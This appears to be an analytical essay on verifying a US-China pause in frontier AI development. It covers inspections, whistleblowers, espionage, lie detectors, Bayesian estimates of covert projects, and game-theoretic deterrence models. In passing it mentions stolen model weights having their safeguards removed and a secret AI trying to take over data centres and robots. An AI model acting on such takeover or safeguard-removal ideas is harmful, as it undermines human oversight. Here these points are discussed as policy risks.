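Someone who exposes a state project risks much more than a job, so Scher suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, mistreating a whistleblower would itself violate the treaty, and credible information could lead to an inspection of the suspected site. Without that inspection, the accused government could simply deny the report.

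Interviews can expose a project even when everyone involved is loyal. Inspectors could question researchers separately about what they worked on and with whom, then look for contradictions. A government might respond by rehearsing the answers or by presenting only people who know nothing. Scher and Thiergart recommend holding interviews in neutral places with guarantees of safety, and think interviews and whistleblower programmes could both be ready within a year. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but a researcher with something to report would be unlikely to do so in front of its officials. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to agreed topics to protect secrets, but this would also leave a dishonest interviewee with fewer answers to prepare.

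Intelligence agencies don't need the other side's permission to intercept messages, break into networks, recruit insiders or look for payments that suggest someone is renting chips or hiring researchers. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer now at the American research organisation RAND, thinks agencies could recruit AI workers by drawing on the doubts many of them have about their own work. Mulligan thinks some would respond better to an appeal about making AI safe than to one about beating China.

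AI also makes spying harder. Cameras and facial recognition can record an intelligence officer and a source visiting the same place a week apart, and software can later connect the two visits. Language models help swindlers invent convincing secrets to sell. A fabricated report of a hidden laboratory could raise a government's estimate of q, the probability of secret work, even though its rival was complying. Other countries also have difficulty checking a government's intelligence, so its certainty may not persuade them.

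All three methods become weaker as AI takes over more of the research. A team of 500 could shrink to a few managers, some technicians and many AI agents. Scher regards undeclared data centres as the hardest problem because, once AI can do the research, a secret project needs computing power but hardly any human experts. Baker and colleagues suggest training AIs that do engineering to refuse forbidden work and report it. A government could remove that training, but the people who removed it would know about the violation.

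Some specialists might remain hard to replace. A government that wanted to defeat the monitoring devices in its declared data centres would probably need experts in hardware security. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 researchers in that field, including graduate students. Inspectors could plausibly offer most of them a confidential conversation.

### Auditors inside the companies

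In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Choussat and Khoja argue that governments could verify a slowdown now, without waiting for tamper-proof monitoring devices. They propose "whole-lab inspection", in which the US and China would each place inspectors inside the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could go anywhere in the offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, code, work logs and records of what the chips are doing, but they couldn't change anything.

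AI companies already collect most of the information inspectors would need. Many record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and they keep logs of experiments. Inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most compute and ask what each is for. They could also have AI agents search the records for anything suspicious. These checks would let governments enforce detailed rules that would be hard to check from network traffic alone, such as a limit on how long AI agents may do research without human supervision.

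An obvious objection is that a rival's inspectors would learn valuable trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that the rival could get most of these secrets anyway, because employees change jobs and share breakthroughs on company messaging systems, and spies can bribe insiders or break into networks. But easy theft is also an argument for keeping inspectors out, because a government whose companies can't stop ordinary spies may not want to give professional ones authorized access. The side with better methods would also reveal more.

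The records belong to the party under inspection, so a government could order a company to falsify them. The proposal's main strength is that it would be difficult to keep hundreds of people's messages, code and job logs consistent with a false story, especially with inspectors in the building. Choussat and Khoja don't estimate how often inspectors would catch a state that tried to falsify its records.

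Current audits offer little guidance because they are much narrower than whole-lab inspection. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, recently questioned several leading companies about the risk of losing control of their systems. In a July 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, a METR employee recalls having to justify each question in advance. Lawyers reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove information before publication. A friend of the employee compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of seeing the blueprints. Companies have so far been unwilling to give outsiders anything close to the access that whole-lab inspection would require.

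Inspectors inside known companies also can't see a project elsewhere. To find one, Choussat and Khoja propose auditing chip suppliers and studying satellite images and electricity use. They say large projects would be hard to hide. But Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took at least 290,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, which suggests that a project could be well equipped before the audits began. Whole-lab inspection could quickly lower the chance of undetected cheating at declared companies, but a government's overall q would still depend on the search for hidden chips.

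### Making all the research public

Plan A goes further than inspection and proposes total research transparency, under which the public could see nearly everything an AI researcher can, including code, experimental results and the design of new models. Frontier research would take place in special data centres that both governments monitor. Model weights and some training data would stay inside, hidden even from the researchers. Members of the public could buy computing time there to run their own experiments on the latest models.

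Anyone planning to cheat in one of these data centres would have to fool academics, rival companies and amateurs as well as a small team of auditors. All of them could search the records, and the cheater couldn't predict what they would look for. Rival companies would have the expertise to spot a violation and a commercial reason to report it. Transparency might also help to expose undeclared projects, since a leading researcher who suddenly stopped appearing in the public record would attract attention.

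The same openness would help secret projects. Plan A's forecasters very roughly estimate that, under total transparency, about 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak to them. If auditors released only redacted reports but researchers could still come and go, about 47 per cent would leak. If researchers and auditors had to stay inside a sealed site, about 14 per cent would. The forecasters still prefer openness, because they worry more about governments regulating AI badly than about covert projects.

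Plan A would try to reduce the damage by directing progress towards advances that are hard to copy. A secret project lacks the chips for larger training runs, and some algorithms work well only at large scale. Publication would also give companies less reason to search for better algorithms, since they couldn't keep an advantage to themselves. The MIRI approach is almost the reverse. Scher would have inspectors review sensitive results before publication and would keep existing methods secret where possible. That suits a pause that stops most frontier research, whereas Plan A lets much of it continue and needs outsiders to judge whether it is safe.

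Total transparency would be hard to negotiate. A post on Planned Obsolescence points out that the world's most powerful companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The METR employee who wrote the post thinks a more limited system of outside audits is more likely.

### Could lie detectors settle the question?

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* forecasts that by 2040 both governments could be very confident that no covert project exists, partly because of better lie detectors. A list of further work for *Plan A* includes lie detectors among its "silver bullet" technologies, along with AI auditors that protect private data. If lie detectors worked, inspectors could question the people who would know about a hidden building instead of having to find it.

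Existing methods are far from good enough. A polygraph records breathing, heart rate and sweating while someone answers questions. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all staff, but Scher, citing a 2003 review by the US National Research Council, says scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening, which means testing many people without evidence against any of them. Treaty inspectors would have to do this kind of testing. Scher would use the results only as a reason to investigate further.

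Newer systems look for signs of lying in a person's face. Mulligan describes a 2025 system that used eye movements, head position and tiny involuntary expressions to separate liars from truth-tellers with 98 per cent accuracy in a laboratory. Mulligan expects it to be less accurate in the field. Volunteers usually have little to lose, while a scientist in a secret weapons programme may have trained for the interview.

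Even a lie detector that is 98 per cent accurate would give inspectors many false alarms if they interviewed 10,000 researchers, of whom 100 were lying about their work on a secret project. The table's figures are for a detector that is equally accurate for liars and truth-tellers.

| Accuracy | Liars caught | Truthful people flagged | Share of flagged people who are lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 1,980 | 4% |
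| 90% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 98% | 98 | 198 | 33% |
| 99.9% | about 100 | about 10 | 91% |

Inspectors might ignore individual results and look at the total. At 98 per cent accuracy, they would flag 296 people if the secret project existed and about 200 if it didn't. That difference is large enough to be informative, but only if they know the error rate precisely. If the detector wrongly flagged 3 per cent of truthful people instead of 2, it would flag 300 people even if there were no secret project.

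Repeating the test would help only with random errors. Someone who seems nervous in one interview will probably seem nervous in the next, and someone who has learned to beat the detector can do it again. Questioning only senior officials would reduce the number of interviews, but false alarms would still be likely. If 50 officials all told the truth, a detector with a 2 per cent false-alarm rate would have a 64 per cent chance of flagging at least one. A government could also keep most of its officials ignorant of the project, so that they could deny it honestly.

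Mass screening would give high confidence only if the detector's false-alarm rate in real interviews fell to something like one in a thousand and it still missed few trained liars. Researchers would also have to measure those rates convincingly, which is difficult because an undetected lie about a secret project looks the same as an honest denial. Governments could test the detector on officials who are hiding real but unrelated secrets and have a strong reason not to get caught. Each side would also need to trust the equipment, but a government with its own copy could train its staff to beat it.

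Plan A allows more time to develop better lie detectors than the 14 years to 2040 suggest, because AI systems as able as top human experts would be doing much of the research from the mid-2030s. However, the same systems could help governments coach liars, and no published result yet comes close to what screening requires. Supporters of a pause disagree about whether to pursue the research. The AI Futures Project wants to speed it up, if it is done openly enough that no single government or company can control the technology. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend it because of the potential for abuse.

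## How likely a secret project is and how far it could get

None of these methods can prove that a rival has no secret project. Each makes some projects easier to find, and a government has to estimate q, the probability that its rival is secretly advancing, from years of partial results. It also has to judge how much an undetected project could achieve, which affects S, the value of pausing while the rival cheats. A hidden cluster that needed thirty years to produce anything dangerous would hardly lower the value of a five-year pause, even if the government were certain it existed.

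### What a quiet year is worth

An inspection that finds nothing should lower q only if it had a fair chance of finding something. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the size of the change. Suppose a government starts with a probability p that its rival has a secret project, and inspectors have a probability d of detecting such a project in any one year. After n years without a detection, the estimate is

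q = p(1 − d)^n / [p(1 − d)^n + 1 − p]

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 rivals have a secret project, so the starting estimate is 20 per cent. If inspectors catch 10 per cent of the remaining projects each year, about 1,181 are still undetected after five years. The 8,000 honest rivals also have clean records, so the chance that a rival with a clean record is hiding a project is 1,181 in 9,181, or 12.9 per cent. If inspectors catch 40 per cent a year, only about 156 projects remain undetected, and the estimate falls to 1.9 per cent.

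Nobody knows which detection rate is closer to the truth. One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought espionage was more than 70 per cent likely to uncover a covert project, at least if governments had already dismantled the factories that make advanced chips. A 70 per cent chance spread evenly over ten years is only about 11 per cent a year, close to the weaker of the two cases.

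The starting estimate is even harder to justify, because no government has ever joined such a pause, so there is no record of cheating. The same reader expected that the United States and China wouldn't attempt a secret project if they feared AI enough to sign. Another reader replied that each country would still gain power by developing AI further than was good for both, so fear would only make them agree on a lower limit and then cheat on it. The first reader answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when it isn't in their interest.

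Inspections can narrow a disagreement like this one without settling it. Suppose one official thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival has a secret project, and another thinks there is a 50 per cent chance. If inspections have a 40 per cent chance of detecting such a project each year and find nothing for five years, the two estimates should fall to 0.4 and 7.2 per cent.

### Projects that no method can see

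The calculation assumes that every project runs the same risk of discovery each year. But a project that escaped detection last year probably did so for a reason that will still apply this year, such as an unusually good hiding place.

Suppose a quarter of the 2,000 projects are invisible to every method the inspectors have. At 40 per cent detection, about 117 of the 1,500 visible projects survive five years. Adding the 500 invisible ones gives 617 projects among 8,617 rivals with clean records, so the estimate is 7.2 per cent instead of 1.9. Even if inspectors eventually caught every visible project, the 500 invisible ones would remain among 8,500 rivals with clean records, so the estimate cannot fall below 5.9 per cent.

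How much this matters depends on the stakes. If C, the value of a pause that both sides keep, is 2.5 and S is 0.6, cheating destroys about three-quarters of the pause's value, and the covert-activity discount is 0.76 times q. Those values of C and S are based on the game in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). If C is 100 and S is −300, the discount is four times q.

| Illustrative case | Estimate of q | Discount if C = 2.5, S = 0.6 | Discount if C = 100, S = −300 |
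|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 15.2% | 80% |
| Five quiet years, 10% detection a year | 12.9% | 9.8% | 51% |
| Five quiet years, 40% detection a year | 1.9% | 1.4% | 8% |
| Five quiet years, 40% detection, a quarter of projects invisible | 7.2% | 5.4% | 29% |

A government with the milder values could accept the undetectable quarter, but one with the harsher values would discount the pause by at least 24 per cent, however long its inspectors kept looking.

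Another five years of the same inspections, finding nothing, would lower the estimated chance of a secret project only from 7.2 to 6.0 per cent. If a new method had exposed half of the projects that current inspections cannot detect to the same 40 per cent risk of discovery, the estimate would have fallen to 4.6 per cent in the first five years. Once the existing methods work reasonably well, money is better spent on a different kind of method than on more frequent visits.

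Combining detection methods helps less if they miss the same projects. Three independent methods that each have a 15 per cent chance of finding a project in a given year have a combined chance of about 39 per cent. If all three would catch the same careless projects and miss the same careful ones, the combined chance is still 15 per cent. Five years without a detection would then lower a 20 per cent estimate that a secret project exists to 10 per cent, compared with 2 per cent if the methods were independent. Shared weaknesses are plausible, because a government that had obtained its chips before the agreement, put them underground and staffed the site with a few loyal people would evade the chip count, the satellites and the whistleblower programme.

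A clean record also goes out of date, because a government that was honest last year may start a project this year. Suppose each honest rival has a 2 per cent chance of starting one each year. At 40 per cent detection, and with no invisible projects, the estimated chance of a secret project settles at about 3 per cent. At 10 per cent detection it settles at about 18 per cent, barely below the initial 20 per cent, because the risk of a new project nearly offsets the reassurance from each year without a detection.

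### When inspectors do find something

Sooner or later inspectors will count fewer chips than they expected, or a defector will describe a laboratory that may not exist. Suppose q, the chance that a rival has a secret project, is 10 per cent, and that inspectors raise an alarm for 90 per cent of rivals with projects and 5 per cent of honest ones. Among 10,000 rivals, the 1,000 with projects would cause 900 alarms and the 9,000 honest ones would cause 450, so two-thirds of alarms would be true.

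A government has very good reason to investigate an alarm that has a one in three chance of being wrong, but such an alarm is a poor reason to end a pause. A second alarm from an independent source would raise the probability that a secret project exists to 97 per cent, but a second intelligence agency's report adds nothing if it relies on the same informant as the first.

False alarms do most of their damage when the rival has a good record. If five quiet years have brought q down to 1.9 per cent, an alarm of the same quality is right only about one time in four. After years of clean inspections, officials should be slower to believe a single bad report, although they may well be quicker to believe it. With the harsher values of C and S, a 25 per cent probability of cheating cancels the whole value of the pause, so even an alarm that is probably false could end it.

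Reducing false alarms is as useful as catching more cheats. If inspectors wrongly accused only 1 per cent of honest rivals, and the starting probability of a secret project (q) were 10 per cent, ten in eleven alarms would be correct. The false-alarm rate matters more in a long pause. At 5 per cent a year, an honest government has a 40 per cent chance of being wrongly accused at least once in ten years, so it needs a way to clear its name.

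### The project under the dam

Plan A includes a branch in which China cheats. Kokotajlo describes it in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. His team imagined the Chinese Communist Party building a secret data centre beneath a hydroelectric power station and filling it with smuggled chips. They then estimated how much power the site would need and how fast its research would go.

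The location makes sense because the electricity would never have to cross the public grid. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so half a million would need 650 megawatts. But they also report that chips' computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, the same computing capacity would draw about 40 megawatts with chips six years newer.

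In this branch, the secret project has about 500,000 H100e. The scenario's world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, with roughly half used for AI research and development, so the project has about 1/200 as much compute as open research. The project's total is toward the low end of what the forecasters think China could divert. At this scale, the range quoted beneath *Additional research for Plan A* comes to between 200,000 and 2.8 million H100e. The median, before investigators find any of the chips, is three times the branch's figure.

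With so few chips, the project goes slowly. By one reader's account of the branch, it would reach top-expert-dominating AI, which outperforms the best human experts in every field, around 2043 and superintelligence around 2044. The open projects in Plan A reach expert level in the mid-2030s, so the secret one would be about eight years behind. The danger is that nobody would be monitoring it, so the government running it could set its expert-level AI to work on a successor while everyone else was still observing the pause.

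### Why one year's work might take more than ten

That reader found the slow pace baffling. Plan A's pause takes full effect in 2030, and in the scenario's branch without an agreement, companies reach superintelligence in 2031. If the world pauses a year short of superintelligence, why would a secret project need more than a decade to get there? Under total research transparency, it could even read most of what the open projects learn.

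The forecasters replied that the speed of progress depends largely on compute, and that the project would have very little compute. They also noted that Plan A favors larger training runs over new algorithms, which leak more easily.

A rough calculation shows how much the first part of the reply can explain. In Gan's model, the speed of research grows with the square root of compute, so four times as many chips double the speed. A project with one two-hundredth of the chips would work at about one-fourteenth of the speed and take about 14 years to do a year's work. That is close to the branch's date, although the AI Futures Project uses its own model. If speed were proportional to compute, the work would take 200 years.

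The result also depends on what the project is compared with. In a reply beneath Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team wrote that a secret project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading laboratories had before the deal. The square-root rule then gives between five and six years. The difference between 30 and 200 may come partly from comparing the project with single companies instead of all AI research, and partly from assuming more hidden chips. Either way, "over a decade" isn't a safe lower bound.

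Two things suggest that the simple rule overestimates the project's speed. In an open race, companies would be adding chips throughout the final year, and AI systems would be doing more and more of the research. A secret project would have to run its AI researchers on the same few chips it needed for experiments. It couldn't easily borrow the expert-level systems that others were using legally because, as the same reply says, inspectors would be monitoring what people asked those systems to do.

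Stealing the weights of such a system would eliminate much of this handicap, since the thieves could skip the training and remove any safeguards. Plan A advises against publishing frontier weights for the same reason. On its default path, which has no pause, it forecasts superintelligence only two months after expert-level AI.

The team's best guess is a roughly 10 per cent chance that such a project would reach expert-level AI undetected before 2040. They put the chance that the deal itself would collapse or seriously weaken by then at about 50 per cent. This risk belongs in the patience factor.

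The 10 per cent figure is the chance that a secret project succeeds if one exists, so it affects S rather than q. Suppose that C is 100, that a successful project would be worth −300 to the other government, and that an unsuccessful one would do no harm. S is then 0.1 × (−300) + 0.9 × 100, or 60. If there is a 20 per cent chance that a project exists, the discount is 8 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if every project succeeded. With the same 10 and 20 per cent chances, a government that valued a successful project at −1,900 would still apply a discount of 40 per cent.

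How far a secret project could get also depends on how long it runs. Kokotajlo thinks that hidden chips would be too few to pose much of a threat within a couple of years, but that over decades a project "would be able to do all sorts of things". Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A*, writes that a government hiding 1.5 per cent of its compute would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. He treats this as a reason to finish the alignment work in that time.

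Kokotajlo also answers people who think a small cluster could succeed quickly. He argues that if hidden chips could produce superintelligence in two years, the main companies, with vastly more chips, could presumably do it in a few months, so the race that a pause prevents would be even more dangerous than it looks. In terms of the discount, the belief that lowers S also raises C. This argument should persuade a government that fears losing control of AI, but one that mainly fears its rival would notice only that the rival could win in two years while its own laboratories were paused.

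### Better algorithms as extra chips

A secret project may be unable to get more chips, but better algorithms let it do more with the ones it has. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a hidden stock of H chips can do after t years what H × g^t chips could do at the start. With g = 3, 500,000 H100e would do the work of 4.5 million after two years and about 120 million after five.

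Recent estimates of g vary a good deal. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several. One, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, is that the training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, which makes g about 2.7. The 95 per cent interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which puts g between about 1.8 and 6.4. Another estimate, for image recognition, is a halving every nine months. A third, for running models instead of training them, is that better algorithms cut the price of a given score on a hard science test by a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.5 to 6.8. Cheaper inference would let a secret project run more AI researchers on each chip.

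The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly 2 to 6, while *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. Some much larger numbers measure the fall in the price of using a model of fixed ability, which is a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. That fall partly reflects cheaper hardware, changes in pricing and the practice of spending more on training to get a smaller model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that, at the same training budget, models gained 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its capability scale, with a median of about 0.4.

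These rates come from a period when thousands of researchers had more chips to experiment with every year. A pause would slow progress by an unknown amount. How far a secret project could get would then depend on how much of the remaining progress reached it.

The table extends the square-root calculation by treating efficiency gains from outside as extra chips. It shows how many years a project would need to do what open research would have done in one.

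| Yearly gain that reaches the project | 1/200 of open compute | 1/67 of open compute | 1/30 of open compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 8 | 5.5 |
| 1.2-fold | 9 | 6 | 4.4 |
| 2-fold | 5.1 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| 3-fold | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 6-fold | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The first column is for the branch's 500,000 H100e and the second is for the forecasters' median of 1.5 million. This crude calculation suggests that leaked algorithms matter more than a few hundred thousand extra chips. Tripling the hidden stock to 1.5 million saves about six years if no algorithms leak, but only about one year if leaks give the project a threefold gain every year.

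It also shows how Plan A's openness could speed up a secret project. If open research kept improving efficiency threefold a year, and the forecasters' leakage estimates (67 per cent under total transparency, 14 per cent from a sealed site) applied to the exponent, leaks would multiply the project's efficiency by about 2.1 a year under transparency and 1.2 from the sealed site. With one two-hundredth of the open compute, the project would need about five years under transparency and between nine and ten with the sealed site. If regulators halved the yearly gain to 1.5-fold and kept everything public, it would need about eight. The branch's slow timetable therefore depends on Plan A's rules against rapid algorithmic progress as well as on the shortage of chips.

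Those rules may be hard to enforce. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. The reader imagined a small agency overwhelmed by complaints about foreign models while companies quietly copied a technique that made their own models smarter. Another reader argued that the plan depends on frontier AI still needing enormous amounts of compute, and that governments should treat any sign that it no longer does as their main tripwire.

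### Does a small project gain less?

Some algorithmic advances help only large training runs, so a secret project would not benefit from them if it were small. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this by measuring the gains at different scales. An earlier estimate put the efficiency gain from better algorithms at 22,000-fold over a decade. For a run of about 10^16 operations, the paper found that the gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that hardware would deliver in the same time under Moore's law. At the scale of 2023's models, 72 per cent of the measured progress (on a logarithmic scale) came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

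This finding is not very reassuring about Plan A's project, which is small only compared with the rest of the world. One H100 performs 10^16 operations in about 25 seconds. Half a million of them would reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 in less than an hour and a half. At that scale, a secret project could use nearly every efficiency gain that developers have found so far. It would miss only later methods that need larger runs than it could carry out. The finding is more reassuring about clusters of tens or hundreds of chips, which inspectors are least likely to find.

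Because progress is concentrated in a few big changes, the future is also hard to predict from averages. After years of modest gains, a single discovery could multiply what every hidden chip can do. One reader observed that the human brain, by a common estimate, performs about 10^15 operations a second, while the forecasters' median secret project could perform more than a million times as many. If someone discovered an algorithm as efficient as the brain, the project would have more than enough hardware to run it.

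In reply to a similar question, the AI Futures Project argues that breakthroughs that need far less compute than frontier systems have been rare. People have long thought about brain-like designs without success, and the team sees no reason why Plan A would make success more likely, except perhaps through advances in neuroscience. That argument is fair for any one year, but a low yearly chance could add up over several decades with millions of expert-level AI systems available to work on the problem.

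### How far published work can take a follower

A country that is behind in AI advances more slowly as it catches up with the leader, because it has less left to copy. In Gan's model, such a country advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Each month, diffusion closes about a tenth of the gap in capability between them. For a follower six months behind, diffusion initially provides 81 per cent of all progress. If the leader stops, diffusion slows as the gap shrinks, so the follower takes 12 months to cover what had been a six-month lead. Once it passes the leader's level, it can advance only through its own research.

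The 81 per cent comes from a model whose parameters Gan chose to match a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time taken from the AI Futures Project, so it can't serve as independent support for Plan A. The model's follower is also a national AI industry working at full speed, with far more compute than a hidden cluster. But the general pattern is plausible. Kokotajlo says that much of China's progress comes from copying ideas that American companies have made public, from leaks and probably espionage, and from distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). All three stop helping once the follower has caught up.

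The two designs would therefore affect a secret project differently. If governments halted frontier research now, as MIRI proposes, the project could quickly learn what was already known but would then have to make every further advance alone. Under Plan A, the open frontier would keep moving until the mid-2030s, and the project could follow some way behind by learning from it. It would lose this help during the pause at expert level, when its advances would start to matter most.

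The projects might also run short of working chips. One reader believed that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If four in five failed every five years and the government couldn't replace them, 500,000 chips would fall to 20,000 in ten years. About three years of threefold annual efficiency gains would offset that loss, so chip failures would delay a project that kept receiving new algorithms but might end one that didn't.

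### What a secret success would be worth

A government that secretly built a superior AI would still have to turn it into power, and the reader who was less afraid of covert projects thought that doing so would usually expose the project. Unless the AI could design a decisive weapon small enough to fit in a basement, its owners would need robots, factories and many more chips, and other governments would notice the construction and bomb it. On this view Plan A is the riskier design, because by 2040 it would have filled the world with data centres and robots that a secret AI could try to take over, whereas in a world that had dismantled its chip factories, the AI's owners would have to build those data centres and robots first.

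Kokotajlo's team sees a danger in giving up advanced chips. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips, which would give its owner little advantage in a world full of monitored AI, could be the most powerful in existence if everyone else had given theirs up. By 2040 its owner might have improved their algorithms tenfold or a hundredfold and be a few years from automating AI research, while negotiations over how to restart development safely dragged on. The team has modelled such situations and doesn't find it obvious whether giving up advanced chips would be safer than continuing to run monitored AI.

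## How much detection is needed to keep both sides in a pause

A government thinking about cheating on a pause will consider how likely inspectors are to catch it and what would happen if they did. Its rival can use the same reasoning to estimate q, the probability of a secret project. If cheating would leave the government worse off on average, q should be low, even if inspectors would miss many violations.

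Detection can deter cheating without being certain. Suppose a government would gain 10 by cheating undetected and lose 30 if inspectors caught it. At a one in four chance of detection, the expected gain and loss cancel out, and at any higher chance, the government should expect to lose by cheating. If the loss were 90, the break-even chance would be one in ten. But detection also has to come within the response window, the time in which a rival can still act, because a government that learns of a secret project too late may have no way to punish it.

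### A game with four outcomes

Gan, an economist, models this reasoning as a game between two countries, each of which can pause or secretly advance. In the main example, each country values survival at 1 and complete strategic control of AI at another 4. The countries share control equally if both pause or both race, but a country gets full control if it advances and its rival doesn't respond. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out both values rises with the number of countries advancing. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

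| Outcome for a country | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause (C) | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and its rival doesn't respond (T) | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race (R) | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances (S) | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by advancing whatever its rival does. A country that advances gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if its rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if its rival advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both paused.

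Racing is worth 1.0 on this scale instead of zero, so the pause is worth only 1.5 more than racing. Cheating by the rival takes away 1.9. As a share of the 1.5 gain, the covert-activity discount is about 1.27 times q, and the pause stops being worthwhile when q reaches 79 per cent. The lower figure of 0.76 times q comes from dividing by the full 2.5, which includes the 1.0 the country would also get from racing.

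### The least monitoring that deters cheating

In Gan's game, the countries agree on a monitoring rate, m, before the pause begins. This is the average number of findings inspectors would make each month if one country cheated. Findings are always true, and both governments see them. After a finding, the country that has been complying can restart its own development. Both countries are then racing, so the cheating country gets R instead of T.

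Findings arrive at random. In a response window of w months, the chance that none arrives is e^(−mw), where e is about 2.718. The expected payoff from cheating is therefore

e^(−mw)T + (1 − e^(−mw))R

Complying pays C. For complying to be at least as good as cheating, the monitoring rate has to satisfy

m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w

With the payoffs in the table, the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. The main example starts with a 12-month response window, so the minimum detection rate is 0.383/12, or 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret project and have only a 32 per cent chance of finding it within the window.

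Such weak monitoring deters cheating because a side loses more if it is caught in time than it gains if it succeeds. Compared with complying, a successful cheat gains 0.7 and one caught in time loses 1.5. At a 32 per cent chance of detection, the expected gain (0.68 × 0.7) and the expected loss (0.32 × 1.5) are both about 0.48.

A country that expects to do badly in an open race gains less from the pause, so deterring it requires a higher chance of timely detection. If a country expected only 45 per cent of control in a race, and the pause preserved the same division, that chance would have to be 38 per cent. A single monitoring rate has to deter both countries, so it must be high enough for the one that is harder to deter.

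### What the governments would pay for

Monitoring also has to be cheap enough for both governments to accept. Gan assumes that a rate of m costs each country 27m. A country will pay no more than it gains from the pause, so the maximum is

m ≤ (C − R)/27

which is 0.056 findings a month. At the minimum rate of 0.032, each country pays 0.86 and keeps 1.64, which is still better than the 1.0 from racing. But monitoring has then used up more than half of what the pause gains.

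With a 12-month window, the price of monitoring must stay below about 47, rather than 27, for an agreement to be possible. A six-month window would raise the minimum level of detection to 0.064, which is more than either country would pay for at the original price, and Gan expects the window to shrink during a pause. The price covers only resources. Governments would also consider the military and commercial secrets that inspectors might learn, so the most detection they would accept could be lower.

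### When a government cheats anyway

At the minimum monitoring rate, a government that tries a breakout has a 68 per cent chance of success. A government that calculates as Gan assumes has no reason to try. But leaders might try anyway if they value control of AI more than their rival realises, or underestimate how likely inspectors are to catch them.

A government could ask for monitoring that keeps the chance of a successful breakout below a limit, b. The minimum detection rate would then be ln(1/b)/w. To catch nine breakouts in ten within a year, inspectors would need a rate of 0.19 a month. That would cost each country 5.2, more than twice the value of the pause. The highest rate the countries would pay for gives only a 49 per cent chance of timely detection. Monitoring would have to cost less than a third as much before both countries would accept the 90 per cent standard.

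How much the difference matters depends on what a government fears. Suppose that C is 100, racing is worth zero, and a successful breakout by the rival is worth −300. Suppose also that the rival has a 10 per cent chance of cheating whatever the monitoring rate. The pause is then worth about 70 if inspectors catch 32 per cent of breakouts in time, and 87 if they catch 90 per cent. A government with such fears has good reason to want much more monitoring than deterrence requires.

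### When the choice comes up every year

Gan's game covers a single round of decisions, but governments in a long pause can reconsider every year. The patience factor, δ, then matters because a government that cheats today risks losing the pause's benefits in later years.

The standard condition for this case appears in Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, which is about sellers who keep their prices high without an explicit agreement. Each seller cooperates until monitoring reveals that the other has undercut it, after which both compete forever. For a pause, competing means racing. Suppose inspectors catch a violation with probability p in the year it happens and never accuse an honest government. A year of cheating gains T − C. If inspectors catch it, the cheat loses C − R in every later year, which is worth δ(C − R)/(1 − δ) today. Cheating therefore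 doesn't pay if

T − C ≤ pδ(C − R)/(1 − δ)

or, rearranged,

δ ≥ (T − C) / [(T − C) + p(C − R)]

This condition assumes that a cheat who escapes detection gains for only one year, but a year of secret AI development might produce a permanent lead. If an undetected year gave the cheat T in every later year as well, the condition would become pδ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R). The table simplifies by treating Gan's payoffs as yearly ones.

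| Chance of detection each year | Patience factor needed if the gain lasts one year | Patience factor needed if the gain is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 | No patience factor is high enough |
| 30% | 0.61 | No patience factor is high enough |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.35 |

A patient government may stay in the pause despite weak detection if the gain from secret work lasts only a year, but if the gain is permanent, even a perfectly patient government must face at least a 32 per cent chance of detection, the same figure as in Gan's game. The one-year column fits a small hidden cluster early in a pause, when a year's work would leave it far from anything decisive. For a project one step from superintelligence, the permanent column is the better fit.

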